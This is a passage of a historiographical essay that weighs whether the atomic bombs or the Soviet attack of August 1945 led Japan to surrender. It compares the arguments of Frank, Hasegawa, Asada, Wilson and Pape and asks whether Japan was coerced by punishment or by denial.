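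Two attacks that do equal damage may have different effects on leaders' decision whether to go on fighting. Burr gives the weight of the Hiroshima bomb as about 9,000 pounds, an ordinary load for one B-29 by Wilson's figures. It exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, more than 3,000 times its own weight. One aircraft did as much damage as hundreds carrying conventional bombs. If Schelling is right that governments give way because of the harm they expect, Japan's leaders had to consider what several hundred bombers could do if the Americans had enough atomic bombs.

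Some of Japan's military leaders seem to have seen Hiroshima as more than just another air raid. According to Frank, once the army could no longer deny that the bomb was atomic, they argued instead that the Americans could not have many more, that the bombs would not be that powerful, or that world opinion would stop their use. Toyoda later testified that he had doubted the United States could drop them "at frequent intervals", partly because radioactive material was hard to obtain. Kawabe, the army's deputy chief of staff, also thought the Americans could not produce many.

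The evidence that Japan's leaders were indifferent to bombing is weaker than Wilson suggests. At the imperial conference on the night of 9 August, Hiranuma asked what the army would do about atomic bombs. Umezu assured him that measures were in hand and said that air raids would never make the army surrender. Wilson takes this to mean that Umezu put atomic and conventional attacks in the same class. He may have, but he was also a general defending his plan in front of his emperor. Wilson also cites *Downfall* as evidence that members of the Big Six mentioned the strategic bombing campaign only twice in the surviving records. But the Japanese government systematically destroyed its records in the weeks before the occupation began, as Asada points out, so the lack of mentions in those that survive is weak evidence of indifference.

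Takagi's diary for 8 August can also be read in two ways. He and Yonai discussed the prime minister's failings, a coming ten per cent cut in Tokyo's rice ration and the lack of good news from Moscow. They mentioned Hiroshima only in passing, and Wilson's impression is that Yonai worried more about rice. But Takagi said that conditions at home had steadily worsened over the previous couple of days, "especially after Hiroshima". Yonai wanted peace because he feared unrest at home, so he saw the bomb and the rice ration as part of the same problem.

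Wilson's argument is stronger on how much the bombs added to the actual danger. Hasegawa puts the American schedule at a third bomb in the second half of August, a fourth in early September and seven in all before 1 November. At that summer's pace, conventional raids would have hit about 40 more towns and cities by then. Hardly any large cities were left, however, and the Japanese leaders did not know the schedule. The bombs' effect on them depended on how large they believed the threat was, and on 9 August they received some new information about that.

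### What Nagasaki added

The Nagasaki bomb disproved the suggestion that the Americans had only one atomic bomb, but nobody on the council is known to have changed sides because of it. Hasegawa quotes the official history of the Imperial General Headquarters, which says no record treated the bomb's effect seriously. He concludes that Japan would have made the same decision without it. Asada also calls the second bomb "unnecessary to induce Japan to surrender", but thinks it probably had a confirming effect. He says it made Suzuki begin to fear that the Americans would keep dropping atomic bombs instead of invading.

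Frank makes the strongest case that the Nagasaki bomb mattered, based on a change in what Anami, the army minister, said that day. At the council that morning, Anami said Japan could not plan on the assumption that the Americans would drop more atomic bombs. At the cabinet meeting that afternoon, he suggested that the United States might have more than a hundred of them and that Tokyo might be next. Frank thinks the news from Nagasaki explains the change. He adds that Anami was undercutting his own case for fighting on, and that the emperor would have noticed if he had heard that the army thought the Americans might have so many bombs.

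This inference is reasonable, but it rests only on the order of events. Anami gave no reason for his new estimate in the accounts that Frank and Hasegawa cite, and he went on demanding the same four conditions. Nobody at the cabinet meeting is known to have switched sides after hearing him. Frank also argues that the council, which Toyoda described as bullish early in the meeting, began to agree on terms only later. But those terms included the four conditions, so if Nagasaki had an effect on the council, it moved members towards an offer that would not have ended the war.

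Suzuki made a more direct remark on the afternoon of 13 August, while the cabinet argued over the American reply. He said that the atomic bombs had nullified the traditional form of homeland defence. He was speaking of the bombs in general, and by then he had known about the Soviet attack for four days. The same day, he also cited the Soviets to Anami as a reason not to wait any longer. Because he used both arguments within a few hours, it is hard to tell which mattered more to him, but his words do suggest that the bombs had undermined his confidence in the army's plan.

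### "A new and most cruel bomb"

The emperor's broadcast of 15 August is the most famous evidence that the atomic bombs led Japan to surrender. Hirohito told his subjects that the enemy had begun to use "a new and most cruel bomb", and did not mention the Soviet Union. Frank argues that a historical figure's recorded words at the time are the best guide to his motives. He finds that Hirohito spoke of the atomic bombs more often than of the Soviets, although the emperor also repeatedly cited "the domestic situation" and his loss of faith in the army's preparations.

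Asada and Frank both say that Hirohito mentioned the atomic bomb at the imperial conference in the early hours of 10 August, but Hasegawa disputes this. He traced the claim to a single diary, kept by Lieutenant Colonel Masahiko Takeshita, who was not in the room. Takeshita was Anami's brother-in-law and probably heard about the conference from him. Togo, Sakomizu, Toyoda and another man who attended left accounts of it, and none of them recorded the emperor mentioning the bomb. Frank replies that the diary is reliable on many other events of that week and that Japan's official military history accepted the entry. The four accounts by people who attended still seem better evidence than Takeshita's secondhand one, so the emperor's reported remark should count for little.

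The broadcast itself is certain, but Sakomizu drafted the rescript, and the cabinet revised it, to persuade an exhausted country to accept defeat. A second rescript, addressed to the armed forces two days later, gave the Soviet attack as a reason and left out the bomb. The cabinet's statement after the broadcast cited both, as did Suzuki's radio address the same day. The broadcast therefore gave only one of several explanations that the government offered that week.

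Some of the men involved later admitted that the bomb had been convenient to blame. In a statement that Wilson takes from *Downfall*, Sakomizu said the idea was to put the responsibility for defeat on the atomic bomb rather than on the military, and called this "a clever pretext". Kido said that military leaders could save some face if they believed science had beaten them. Yonai had said something similar at the time, telling Takagi on 12 August that the bombs and the Soviet attack were "gifts from the gods" because the government would not have to admit that it was stopping the war out of fear of conditions at home.

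These remarks weaken the broadcast as evidence of why Hirohito decided to surrender. But they also suggest that the bomb may have shortened the war by giving generals an excuse to give up without admitting failure, even if nobody surrendered because of the damage it did. Kido made a similar point when he denied that the bomb had driven the government to end the war and said that it had "assisted" the peace party.

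Frank's best evidence that the bomb was more than a pretext is a private letter Hirohito wrote to his son, the crown prince, shortly after the formal surrender. He wrote that Japan had lost because its armed forces underestimated the British and Americans and put spirit ahead of science. He did not mention the Soviets. The letter deserves some weight because he was not trying to persuade the public. But he was explaining why Japan lost the war, not why he ended it in the second week of August, and "science" includes much more than the atomic bomb.

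### The bombs without the Soviet attack

If the atomic bombs ended the war, they should have been able to do so without the Soviet attack. Kido and Sakomizu both said after the war that the bombs could have. Kido added that the Soviet attack made it easier to end the war, and in a 1967 interview he called the bombs and the attack "both crucial elements". Hasegawa trusts neither man on this, with some reason, since Kido in particular had spent years building up the story of the emperor's intervention.

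In 1946, the Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably by 1 November, even without the atomic bombs or the Soviet attack. The historian Barton Bernstein later found that the Survey's own interviews did not support this conclusion. Hasegawa, Asada and Frank agree with him.

Hasegawa thinks the two bombs alone would probably not have been enough. Even after Nagasaki, Japan would have gone on waiting for Moscow's answer until the Soviets attacked later in August. He admits he cannot say how many more bombs it would have taken to make the leaders give up on Moscow, or whether further bombing would have weakened the public's resolve or hardened it. Frank thinks Japan would have surrendered after two bombs, by the end of August or very early September. He bases this estimate on the blockade and the food shortage as well as the bombs, and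 on a new bombing directive of 11 August, which turned the B-29s against Japan's railways and would have brought famine to the cities. He also expects that commanders overseas would have held out longer.

Both men are guessing at how long Hirohito would have waited. The council was due to meet on the morning of 9 August whether or not the Soviets attacked, and the news of Nagasaki would have arrived during that meeting. Sakomizu remembered that Suzuki had called the meeting to discuss ending the war, but Yonai, talking to Takagi the day before, thought it would discuss the independence of "East India".

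## Did the Soviet attack end the war?

News of the Soviet attack reached Tokyo about six hours before Japan's leaders held their first serious discussion of surrender terms. Hasegawa's book *Racing the Enemy* (2005) makes the fullest case that the attack did more than the atomic bombs to bring about the surrender. Others had argued this before him. A 2005 *Japan Times* review of the book, *Soviet checkmate finished Japan*, credits Murray Sayle with challenging the older consensus in a 1995 *New Yorker* article. In a 2006 reply, Asada called Hasegawa's view a long-standing article of faith among Japan's left-wing historians.

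In his 2007 essay, Hasegawa denies that either the atomic bombs or the Soviet attack was a "knock-out punch". He thinks the immediate cause of Japan's surrender was the emperor's decision, which a small group of ministers, courtiers and aides engineered, and that the Soviet attack gave this group its strongest motive. He later told Hibiki Yamaguchi and Fumihiko Yoshida in *Conversations with Tsuyoshi Hasegawa* (2023) that there was "no smoking gun", because the government had burned its papers and the Imperial Household Agency had not released its own. He still ranked the Soviet attack first, based on circumstantial evidence.

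The attack could have influenced Tokyo politically, by changing what Japan could hope to get from diplomacy, or militarily, through the defeat in Manchuria. The Moscow Times (2010) puts the deaths in two weeks of fighting in Manchuria at 84,000 Japanese and 12,000 Soviet soldiers. Hirohito first decided to surrender about a day after the invasion began, so most of this fighting came too late to affect that decision. Hasegawa's case therefore depends mainly on the political effect.

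### What the attack changed in Tokyo

Until 9 August, Togo and his colleagues could put off deciding on the Potsdam Proclamation while they waited for Moscow to answer their request for mediation. The journalist who phoned Togo and Sakomizu with news of the Soviet attack remembered that both were dumbfounded, and that Togo repeatedly asked whether he was sure. Sakomizu wrote in 1964 that he felt "as if the ground on which I stood was collapsing". Suzuki says in his biography that he finally made up his mind when "what we had been afraid of and tried to avoid at any cost" had happened.

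The attack also revealed that the Soviets had deceived Japan. In April, Molotov had assured the Japanese ambassador that the neutrality pact would stay in force for another year, while Stalin was already preparing to break it. Togo had based his policy on that assurance. Hasegawa, drawing on an account by Togo's deputy, thinks Togo pressed for surrender partly to make up for his mistake.

Frank accepts much of this. He agrees that the Soviet attack mattered more than the bombs to the ministers who wanted peace, and that the news prompted the emperor to tell the government to discuss ending the war. But he objects that discussing terms is not surrendering. The best the council could produce that morning was the offer with four conditions. According to Frank, this was the most favourable set of terms that officials had drafted for Konoye's mission, before either the bombs or the attack.

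Hasegawa also argues that the attack changed which enemy Japan's leaders preferred to deal with. Before 9 August, they had seen Moscow as their best hope of a tolerable peace. Afterwards, an early surrender to the Americans looked like the safest way to keep the imperial house, which might not survive if the Soviets shared in the occupation. Since February, Konoye had been warning the emperor about a communist revolution.

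The evidence for this fear is suggestive but thin. Shigemitsu recalled in his memoirs that on the afternoon of 9 August he stressed to Kido what further Soviet expansion would mean for the imperial household. Kido then went to the emperor and came back with his support for a single condition. On 13 August, Suzuki reportedly told Anami that if Japan delayed further, the Soviets would take Hokkaido, the northernmost main island, as well as Manchuria, Korea and southern Sakhalin. "We must end the war when we can deal with the United States," he said. This would be excellent evidence if it were better sourced, but it comes from a popular history by Kazutoshi Hando that gives no references. Hasegawa nevertheless thinks Hando's sources were reliable.

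Hasegawa told Yamaguchi and Yoshida that Stalin asked Truman for an occupation zone in Hokkaido and part of Tokyo. Japanese leaders therefore had good reason to fear a Soviet occupation, but the request doesn't show how much that fear influenced them. Hasegawa concedes that the Soviet attack's effect on the emperor and his advisers is difficult to document, and that he relies partly on conjecture.

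He is less convincing on why the leaders hardly mentioned the Soviets in their discussions after 9 August. He takes their silence as proof of denial, because he says they did not want to admit how badly they had misjudged Stalin. They may well have been ashamed, but he cannot fairly count silence as evidence that the Soviet attack mattered when he treats the lack of any recorded reaction to Nagasaki as a sign that the bomb had little effect.

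### Did the army expect it?

Asada argues that the Soviet attack shocked Japan's leaders less than the bomb did because the army had expected the attack. The Army General Staff had been forecasting one since before the summer, but Hasegawa found in the official military histories that its forecasts changed.

| Date in 1945 | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 8 June | The Soviet Union will probably enter the war once Japan is weak enough, perhaps in the summer or autumn |
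| End of June | At the current rate of reinforcement, Soviet forces will be ready by August |
| Early July | An attack this year is unlikely; first moves in Manchuria may come in September and large operations after February 1946 |
| End of July | Colonel Suenari Shiraki: possibly as early as 10 August. Colonel Suetaka Tanemura: not until after the Americans have landed |

Shiraki spoke for the division that handled intelligence on the Soviet army. Tanemura, who headed the war guidance division and had long insisted on keeping the Soviets neutral, accused him of exaggerating the danger. "Stalin is not so stupid as to attack Japan hastily," he said. Tanemura's division had close ties to the Bureau of Military Affairs, which Hasegawa calls the nerve centre of the General Staff, and his view prevailed. Shiraki had the date almost right. After Hiroshima, when the Japanese ambassador's request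 for a meeting showed that Japan had not given up, Stalin brought the attack forward by 48 hours.

The Kwantung Army, the Japanese force in Manchuria, was also optimistic. Its chief of staff, Hikosaburo Hata, later said the army had believed it could count on Soviet neutrality until the spring of 1946, though it had seen a slight chance of an attack in the autumn.

On 8 August, hours before the invasion, the Bureau of Military Affairs was studying how to answer a Soviet ultimatum demanding that Japan leave the Asian mainland. It considered four responses:

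- reject the demand and fight the Soviet Union as well as the United States and Britain;
- make peace with the United States and Britain at once and fight only the Soviet Union;
- accept the demand in return for Soviet neutrality;
- accept it and draw the Soviet Union into the war on Japan's side.

The army preferred either of the last two. Hasegawa reasonably calls this wishful thinking, because it assumed that Stalin would give Japan a chance to bargain. Frank, too, thinks the senior officers believed what they wanted to believe. So both largely agree that the army knew an attack was possible but was surprised by its timing. Asada complained that Hasegawa's *Racing the Enemy* described an army that did not expect the attack at all. Hasegawa's later account of the split between the intelligence officers and their superiors is more accurate.

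The bureau had also drafted a policy in case the Soviets entered the war. Japan would fight them only in self-defence, without declaring war, and would keep negotiating with Moscow. The army would impose martial law at home. A paper for the Supreme War Council added that Japan should end the fighting with the Soviets as soon as possible and continue the war against the United States, Britain and China. Japan did not declare war on the Soviet Union after 9 August. These papers support Hasegawa's view that the army badly misjudged Stalin, but they also show that it planned to go on fighting the Americans even if it failed to keep the Soviets out.

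### Kawabe's two entries

Kawabe, the army's deputy chief of staff, had pressed the Foreign Ministry hard to keep the Soviets neutral, so his diary is a good test of how the Soviet attack affected the army's leaders. Asada quotes Kawabe's entry for 9 August, in which he did not even want to consider peace, as evidence that the attack had little effect. Hasegawa compares that entry with what Kawabe had written two days earlier.

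On 7 August, after reading the reports from Hiroshima, Kawabe wrote in his diary that they had "seriously disturbed" him. Hasegawa points out that he used the word *shigeki* (stimulus) rather than the stronger *shogeki* (shock). Kawabe added that the military situation had become more difficult and that Japan must be tenacious and fight on. In his entry for 9 August, he exclaimed that the Soviets had "finally risen" and admitted that he had misjudged them, though he also claimed that the army had "half anticipated" the attack. The only reason he now gave for fighting was the honour of "the Yamato race", the Japanese people. That night he wrote that to go on fighting would mean death but to make peace would mean ruin.

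Hasegawa concludes that the Soviet attack shocked Kawabe much more than Hiroshima had and left him with no strategic reason to continue the war. Kawabe does sound more shaken in the second entry. But one noun and an exclamation mark are weak evidence for comparing the two shocks, and on 7 August the army had still not accepted that the Hiroshima bomb was atomic. Frank is willing to assume that the attack was the bigger shock but points out that it did not make Kawabe want to accept the Potsdam terms. Instead, Kawabe proposed martial law and a military dictatorship, and Anami liked the plan.

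Kawabe gave up only when he learned of Hirohito's decision on 10 August. "Alas, everything is over," he wrote in his diary. He saw that the emperor had lost all trust in the military, and admitted that he could not have promised victory either. Frank concludes from the timing that the emperor's loss of confidence, rather than the bombs or the Soviet attack, broke the generals' will. Hasegawa thinks Kawabe's resolve collapsed so easily because the reasons for it had already disappeared. Both explanations fit the diary, and the bombs could also have helped weaken his resolve.

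In November 1949 Oi, who also interviewed Togo, asked Kawabe whether the bomb or the Soviet attack had done more to end the war. Kawabe believed the bomb had impressed him more than it had other people, but he knew enough about atomic weapons to doubt that the Americans could make many of them. The atomic bomb had not hit Tokyo, the army was used to air raids, and the full horror of Hiroshima became clear only gradually. The Soviet attack was "a great shock when it actually came", because the army had long imagined the huge Soviet forces in Europe turning on Japan.

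Kawabe then declined to choose between the two shocks, saying they had come in such quick succession that "I cannot give a definite answer". Hasegawa is right that the testimony favours the Soviet attack "up to the last sentence", but that sentence was Kawabe's answer to the question.

### What other officers remembered

Toyoda, the navy's chief of staff, was less cautious when he testified in August 1949. He thought the Soviet attack had done more than the bombs to hasten the surrender, because it left the army and navy unable to draw up any reasonable plan and ended the hope of mediation. He also said the time had come to accept the Potsdam terms. Yet on 9 August 1945 he had insisted on four conditions, and on 14 August he was still arguing against accepting the American reply.

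Others gave similar testimony. Sumihisa Ikeda, who ran the government's General Planning Agency and had served in the Kwantung Army, said he felt "our chances were gone" when he heard of the attack. Anami's secretary, Saburo Hayashi, was confident that the attack had strengthened Anami's feeling that the war must end soon. But Frank notes that when Anami accepted the surrender, he mentioned neither the bombs nor the Soviets, and said only that the emperor had personally appealed to him.

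Frank gives little weight to statements that Kawabe and Toyoda made years later. Hasegawa asks what these officers stood to gain by stressing the Soviet attack, especially to American interrogators who, he says, had an interest in proving that the bombs were decisive. He also points out that Frank relies on testimony Suzuki gave in December 1945, which was also after the events. These are fair objections, but the army's earliest statements were also inconsistent. In September 1945 the Bureau of Military Affairs told the Diet, Japan's parliament, that the Soviet attack had not directly affected its belief that it would win the battle for the homeland. It also denied that the atomic bomb had directly affected its preparations. Two months later, the Army Ministry told the occupation authorities that the Soviet attack had "the most direct impact" on the decision to surrender.

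### Had Japan already given up Manchuria?

Frank's main military objection is that Japan had accepted the loss of most of Manchuria before the Soviets invaded. On 9 June, after a tour of the mainland, Umezu told the emperor that the Kwantung Army had shrunk to a skeleton force and would run out of ammunition after its first major battle. Under a secret plan, it would abandon all of Manchuria except a small triangle along the Korean border. Frank compares this to defending the United States by withdrawing every soldier to Florida, Georgia and parts of two neighbouring states. Japanese staff officers estimated that the whole army had the fighting power of fewer than seven divisions. The Soviets had massed more than 5,000 armoured vehicles against it.

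Hasegawa does not dispute the plan, and traces it to an order of September 1944. He replies that Japan had not abandoned hope of Soviet neutrality. According to the Army Ministry's answers in November 1945, Japan would have given up Manchuria to keep the Soviets out of the war. Masakazu Amano, head of operations at Imperial General Headquarters, testified that there was no definite plan for holding off the Soviets for long while also fighting the decisive battle against the Americans. The two historians are partly answering different questions here, since the army could be ready to lose most of Manchuria and still depend on Moscow staying out of the war.

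Frank also argues that Hirohito decided to surrender before leaders in Tokyo knew how badly the fighting in Manchuria was going. Hasegawa answers that the military situation there mattered little, because Soviet entry into the war had by itself ended the hope of mediation. This is a good answer, but it means that the destruction of the Kwantung Army cannot be part of his explanation for the emperor's first decision.

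The Soviets had to cross the sea to threaten Japan itself, and Frank stresses how few ships they had for this. They could land only light forces, with hardly any tanks or artillery. Their landing on Shimushu, in the Kuril Islands, came close to disaster against a modest Japanese garrison. Hasegawa replies by quoting Frank's own *Downfall*, which rated the chances of a Soviet landing on Hokkaido as "very good". The Japanese had 114,000 troops to defend the island, but these were spread over three areas, and they had prepared no defenses at Rumoi, where the Soviets intended to land.

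Frank still thought in 2006 that the Soviets had an excellent chance of taking half or all of Hokkaido, which makes Suzuki's reported fear of losing it quite realistic. But Hokkaido is at the opposite end of Japan from Kyushu, where the army expected to fight the Americans. The Soviets could have seized territory in the north and demanded a say in the occupation, but they could have done little to decide the battle in the south. This helps explain why the generals did not think the Soviet attack had ruined their plan.

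### Whose last hope?

*Racing the Enemy* repeatedly describes Soviet mediation as Japan's "last hope". Frank thinks this is the book's central mistake. Mediation was the last hope of Togo, Konoye and others who wanted an early peace, but the military leaders had put their hopes in Ketsu-Go, the plan to inflict heavy casualties on the American invasion force and then bargain. They tolerated the approach to Moscow as long as it involved no great concessions. Frank adds that the slow and vague diplomacy of that summer is hard to reconcile with the idea that all of Japan's leaders saw it as their last chance.

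Umezu, the army's chief of staff, defended Ketsu-Go in front of the emperor on the night of 9 August. According to one record of the conference, he said the Soviet attack was disadvantageous but "did not create a situation calling for unconditional surrender". According to another, he said that preparations for the homeland battle were complete and that Japan should not give up the chance of "one last blow" against America and Britain.

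Hasegawa replies that Ketsu-Go depended on Soviet neutrality, so the generals' insistence on fighting no longer made strategic sense. Even Asada has written that the attack "spelled the strategic bankruptcy of Japan". But this is an argument about what the generals should have concluded. Umezu may have sounded more confident than he felt, since he was defending his own plan. Still, he, Anami and Toyoda all kept demanding four conditions after they knew about the attack, so it had not yet persuaded them to accept terms that would end the war.

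Asada and Frank think the generals gave way only because of the emperor's decision. If they are right, the Soviet attack could still have ended the war by persuading him to surrender, but there is little direct evidence that it did. Frank finds no record of Hirohito mentioning the Soviets at the conference on the night of 9 August. He spoke instead about weak defences near Tokyo, where a Soviet landing was impossible. On 14 August he did cite the Soviet attack to his senior officers, together with the enemy's "scientific power", which Frank takes to mean the atomic bombs.

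*Racing the Enemy* also counts the reasons that Hirohito and other Japanese leaders gave for ending the war. In Frank's summary, two of twelve statements put the bombs first, three put the Soviet attack first and seven cited both. Frank rightly says that other men's opinions are poor evidence of what Hirohito was thinking, and that the count supports neither side's claim about which factor mattered more. The case for the Soviet attack is strongest for Togo and Suzuki, who had been waiting for Moscow's answer. For Hirohito, it depends heavily on what Shigemitsu told Kido on 9 August and what Kido then told Hirohito, and no one recorded their conversation.

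### The rescript to soldiers and sailors

Hirohito's rescript to his armed forces on 17 August mentioned the Soviet attack but not the bomb, the reverse of his broadcast two days earlier. He said that now the Soviet Union had joined the war, continuing to fight would endanger "the very foundation of the empire's existence". Hasegawa criticised Frank for ignoring this document in *Downfall*. Frank replied that he had thought the reason for it was obvious.

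Frank's explanation is that Hirohito was speaking to commanders who might refuse to surrender. When Tokyo radioed the decision overseas, the senior officers of the China Expeditionary Army and the Southern Army replied that they would not comply. Together they commanded a quarter to a third of Japan's soldiers. Anami had warned on the night of 9 August that this might happen, and two days later Kawabe wrote that he expected it. Frank thinks commanders on the Asian mainland would find the Soviet attack a far more persuasive reason to surrender than bombs dropped on cities in Japan.

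The government seems to have prepared the second text in advance. After the conference of 14 August, Sakomizu was short of time and asked a subordinate, Michio Kihara, to write it while he revised the main rescript. Hasegawa thinks Kihara had probably finished by the 15th, but does not know whether Kihara consulted any military leaders, or why one text named only the bomb and the other only the Soviets. Frank thinks the government drafted the second text because it expected trouble from the overseas commanders. Hasegawa also thinks it was aimed at officers who might want to fight on, so he and Frank largely agree about its purpose.

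Hirohito's two statements therefore most likely gave different reasons because they addressed different audiences. But if he chose his reasons to suit the soldiers on 17 August, he could equally have chosen them to suit the public on 15 August. Frank cannot discount the rescript to the soldiers on these grounds and still treat the broadcast as good evidence of the emperor's motives.

The rescript is more useful as evidence of how the government hoped to make its forces obey. Frank accepts that the Soviet attack was important in securing their obedience, and even critical for the overseas commanders. Their obedience was still uncertain after the rescript. On 18 August the garrison on Shimushu was close to crushing the Soviet landing when its regional headquarters ordered it to stop fighting except in self-defence. The next day, Imperial Headquarters, in the emperor's name, forbade even self-defence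 because it feared that a victory there could upset the surrender everywhere else. The regional headquarters did not order its troops on Sakhalin to surrender until 26 August.

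## Was Japan compelled by punishment or by the loss of its last plan?

Historians disagree about whether the atomic bombs or the Soviet attack moved Japan's leaders to surrender. To judge whether bombing populations compels governments, we also need to know how the event moved them. If Hirohito gave in to save his remaining cities, punishment worked. If Hiroshima convinced him that the Americans no longer needed to land on Kyushu, where his army hoped to inflict heavy losses, the bomb worked as denial. Or the bomb may only have given the leaders an excuse for a surrender they already wanted.

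The Soviet attack is just as hard to classify. It ended Togo's hope of mediation, which was a diplomatic plan rather than a military one. It gave the army a second enemy to fight, which is closer to denial. It also raised the prospect of a communist occupation, which threatened the throne more than it threatened civilians. And it could serve as an excuse, since Konoye, according to Hasegawa, said on hearing the news that it might be a "god-sent gift" for controlling the army. So even agreement on whether the Soviet attack or the bombs mattered more would not settle whether Japan was compelled by punishment or by the loss of its last plan.

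### Pape's case for denial

In a 1993 article, *Why Japan Surrendered*, and again in *Bombing to Win*, Pape argued that Japan's leaders gave in because they stopped believing they could hold the home islands against an invasion. He gives three causes. By the summer of 1945 the Allied blockade had cut off all supplies from overseas. The fall of Okinawa in June brought American tactical aircraft within range of Kyushu. The speed of the Soviet advance in Manchuria suggested that the army at home would do no better. He thinks Japan would probably have surrendered at about the same time in August even without the atomic bombs or any other strategic bombing.

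To test this, he rated the danger to civilians and the danger of losing the home islands at each stage of the war's last year, and looked at when each group of leaders became more willing to surrender.

| Event | Danger to civilians | Danger of losing the home islands | Who became readier to surrender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marianas fall, July 1944 | Low | Low | No group |
| Bombing from the Marianas, November 1944 | Medium | Low | No group |
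| Massed fire raids, March 1945 | High | Low | No group |
| Invasion of Okinawa, April | High | Medium | Civilian leaders |
| Fall of Okinawa, June | High | High | Civilian leaders, emperor, military |
| Hiroshima, 6 August | Very high | High | Emperor, some civilian leaders |
| Soviet attack, 9 August | Very high | Very high | Military, remaining civilian leaders |

Pape counts seven changes of view among Japan's leaders. Five followed a rise in military danger, at most two followed the atomic bomb, and none followed the fire raids. The finding on the fire raids is the strongest part of his case. In the month when much of Tokyo burned, the civilian leaders mostly discussed a separate peace with China. They knew people were living on well under 2,000 calories a day, but still ordered huge stocks of food for the army.

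The evidence for June is also good. On 12 June Admiral Kiyoshi Hasegawa reported to the emperor that factories were short of materials, that much of what they made was defective, and that the navy's suicide units could not cope with an invasion. Eight days later Hirohito told Togo that this report and another from Umezu had convinced him that Japan must end the war without delay. On the night of 9 August he complained that fortifications on the coast near Tokyo, which the army had promised for June, were still unfinished. "How can we repel the invaders?" he asked. But in the same speech he said he could not bear to see his innocent people suffer any longer.

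Pape is much less convincing on August. He codes the military as accepting immediate surrender from 9 August because of the Soviet attack, although Anami, Umezu and Toyoda were still demanding four conditions that night. He admits in a note to his table that they gave up the extra conditions only at the emperor's request. He attributes the emperor's final change to Hiroshima, relying on Kido's doubtful later account. If that is right, the bomb changed the emperor's mind and he then brought the army to accept surrender, so his change mattered more than several of the other six. If Kido's account is wrong, nobody knows when Hirohito made up his mind.

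Pape also writes that no army leader ever claimed defeat in Manchuria was irrelevant to the defence of Japan, but the army told the Diet almost exactly that in September 1945. His evidence about Suzuki is stronger. Suzuki reportedly reacted to the news from Manchuria by asking, "Is the Kwantung Army that weak? Then the game is up."

He concedes that without Hirohito's intervention the surrender might have come days later, weeks later or not at all. This is hard to reconcile with his confidence that Japan would have surrendered in August without the atomic bombs, since his own table gives Hiroshima as the reason the emperor changed his mind.

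### Winning without a landing

The bomb may have been a form of denial. Ketsu-Go was a plan to coerce Washington. Shuichi Miyazaki, the army's chief of operations, hoped to hit the first American landing so hard that the Americans would abandon or delay a second. The plan depended on an invasion, and without one the generals had no strategy left except national suicide. In his December 1945 testimony, Suzuki said the council concluded after the atomic bomb that the United States would no longer try to land, and so decided to sue for peace. Frank drew the same conclusion in *Downfall*.

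Hasegawa replies that the army did not share Suzuki's view. Anami kept promising to inflict terrible losses on the landing force, which makes sense only if he still expected a landing. He was right, because American planners never replaced the invasion with atomic bombing. The army also told the Diet that the bomb would be very hard to use on a battlefield, where the two sides would be close together and the units scattered. That is a reasonable answer to the fear that atomic bombs would destroy the defences on Kyushu, but it does not address the fear that the Americans would stay away from Kyushu and bomb Japan until it surrendered.

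The Americans were already having doubts about the landing. Frank argues that decoded messages revealed such a large Japanese build-up on Kyushu that the invasion, set for 1 November, would not have gone ahead as ordered. The US Navy wanted to abandon any invasion of the home islands, while the army wanted to land on Kyushu or elsewhere. Pape thinks the defenders were too short of equipment to resist strongly, and cites wartime American estimates of about 25,000 Allied deaths on Kyushu and 15,000 on Honshu. The two men disagree about how badly Ketsu-Go was failing. If Frank is right, the plan was close to deterring the landing, but this would not have saved Japan, because the Americans could have continued the blockade and the bombing.

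Punishment therefore belongs in the explanation of the bomb's effect, alongside denial. A siege defeats a plan to fight on the beaches only if the people under siege cannot hold out. Suzuki could believe that America would win without landing because he had seen what its bombers did to cities. In Pape's formula, the bomb both lowered Japan's chance of success and raised the harm it could expect from resisting.

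### Deciding and obeying

Frank distinguishes the decision to surrender from the armed forces' obedience to it, which makes it easier to see where each cause could have worked. The two steps depended on different men with different reasons. Togo had lost his hope of mediation. The generals in Tokyo gave way after the emperor turned against their plan. The commanders in China and South-East Asia had large armies that the B-29s were not attacking, so destroying Japanese cities gave the Americans little leverage over them. The Soviet attack was a better reason for these commanders to stop.

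The emperor could not order the surrender whenever he liked. In April, according to Pape, former prime minister Hideki Tojo threatened an army coup if Japan accepted unconditional surrender. Some at the Army General Staff College held that an officer could disobey a mistaken imperial decision and still be loyal, because his first duty was to preserve the imperial system. After the war, Toyoda was asked whether the navy would have accepted an earlier order from the emperor to stop fighting. He said it was difficult to know, because people who still see any chance of success find it very hard to accept that it is time to quit.

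Toyoda's answer suggests that surrender required both the emperor's authority and doubt about the military plan, Ketsu-Go. The plan had to look doubtful before the generals would obey an order to surrender, but even then they did not propose acceptable terms until Hirohito spoke. Frank also suggests that Kido may have approved the offer with four conditions on 9 August because the army seemed to consent to it. If so, Kido was already worried about whether the army would obey before the emperor had decided on terms.

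Frank thinks Hirohito dwelt on the unfinished defences in his speech that night because he wanted to destroy the generals' confidence in Ketsu-Go, which kept them fighting. This is plausible, since his listeners might have refused to obey. If Frank is right, the speech is weaker evidence for denial than it first appears, because the emperor was choosing arguments to persuade soldiers, as he did again in his rescript of 17 August.

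### Fear of hunger and revolt

Yonai told Takagi that he had argued for ending the war "more than anything else because I was afraid of domestic conditions". In the same conversation, he called the bombs and the Soviet attack "gifts from the gods" but said that neither was his reason for wanting peace.

Other leaders shared this fear. When Kido proposed in June that the emperor should act to end the war, one of his main reasons was the danger of public disorder. In the argument over the American reply in August, he warned Suzuki that tens of millions of innocent people would suffer from air raids and starvation, and added, "More important, there might be unrest." Kido met the head of the Tokyo police on 13, 14 and 15 August to hear about the danger. Frank finds that Hirohito mentioned the situation at home at both imperial conferences and in both rescripts, and the emperor gave no other reason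 so regularly that week.

There was very little actual unrest. Pape reports no mass demonstrations and only 325 prosecutions for antiwar statements in 1945, about twice the number in 1944. Frank agrees that the leaders greatly exaggerated the danger of unrest, but he thinks American attacks would soon have made it real.

This looks like punishment working slowly and indirectly. Douhet expected a bombed population to rise up and demand peace. The Japanese people did not rise up, but some of their rulers wanted to end the war because they feared an uprising. Hasegawa argues that the leaders would have sacrificed millions more lives to preserve the *kokutai*, and that the bomb damage worried the men around the emperor mainly because it might cause a revolt that would end the imperial house.

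Pape could easily have missed this effect because he looks for a change of view after each increase in the bombing, while fear of hunger and disorder probably grew over months. He attributes the changes in June to the fall of Okinawa, but Kido also raised the danger to public order that month.

Even so, the blockade and the food shortage helped cause the fear of revolt along with the bombing, and Frank treats the blockade and the bombing as a single campaign. The fear mattered most to Yonai, Kido and others close to the throne, but it did not sway everyone, and the army's plans for a crisis included martial law. After five months of fire raids, the men who feared a revolt had still not managed to end the war.

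### If one of the causes had been missing

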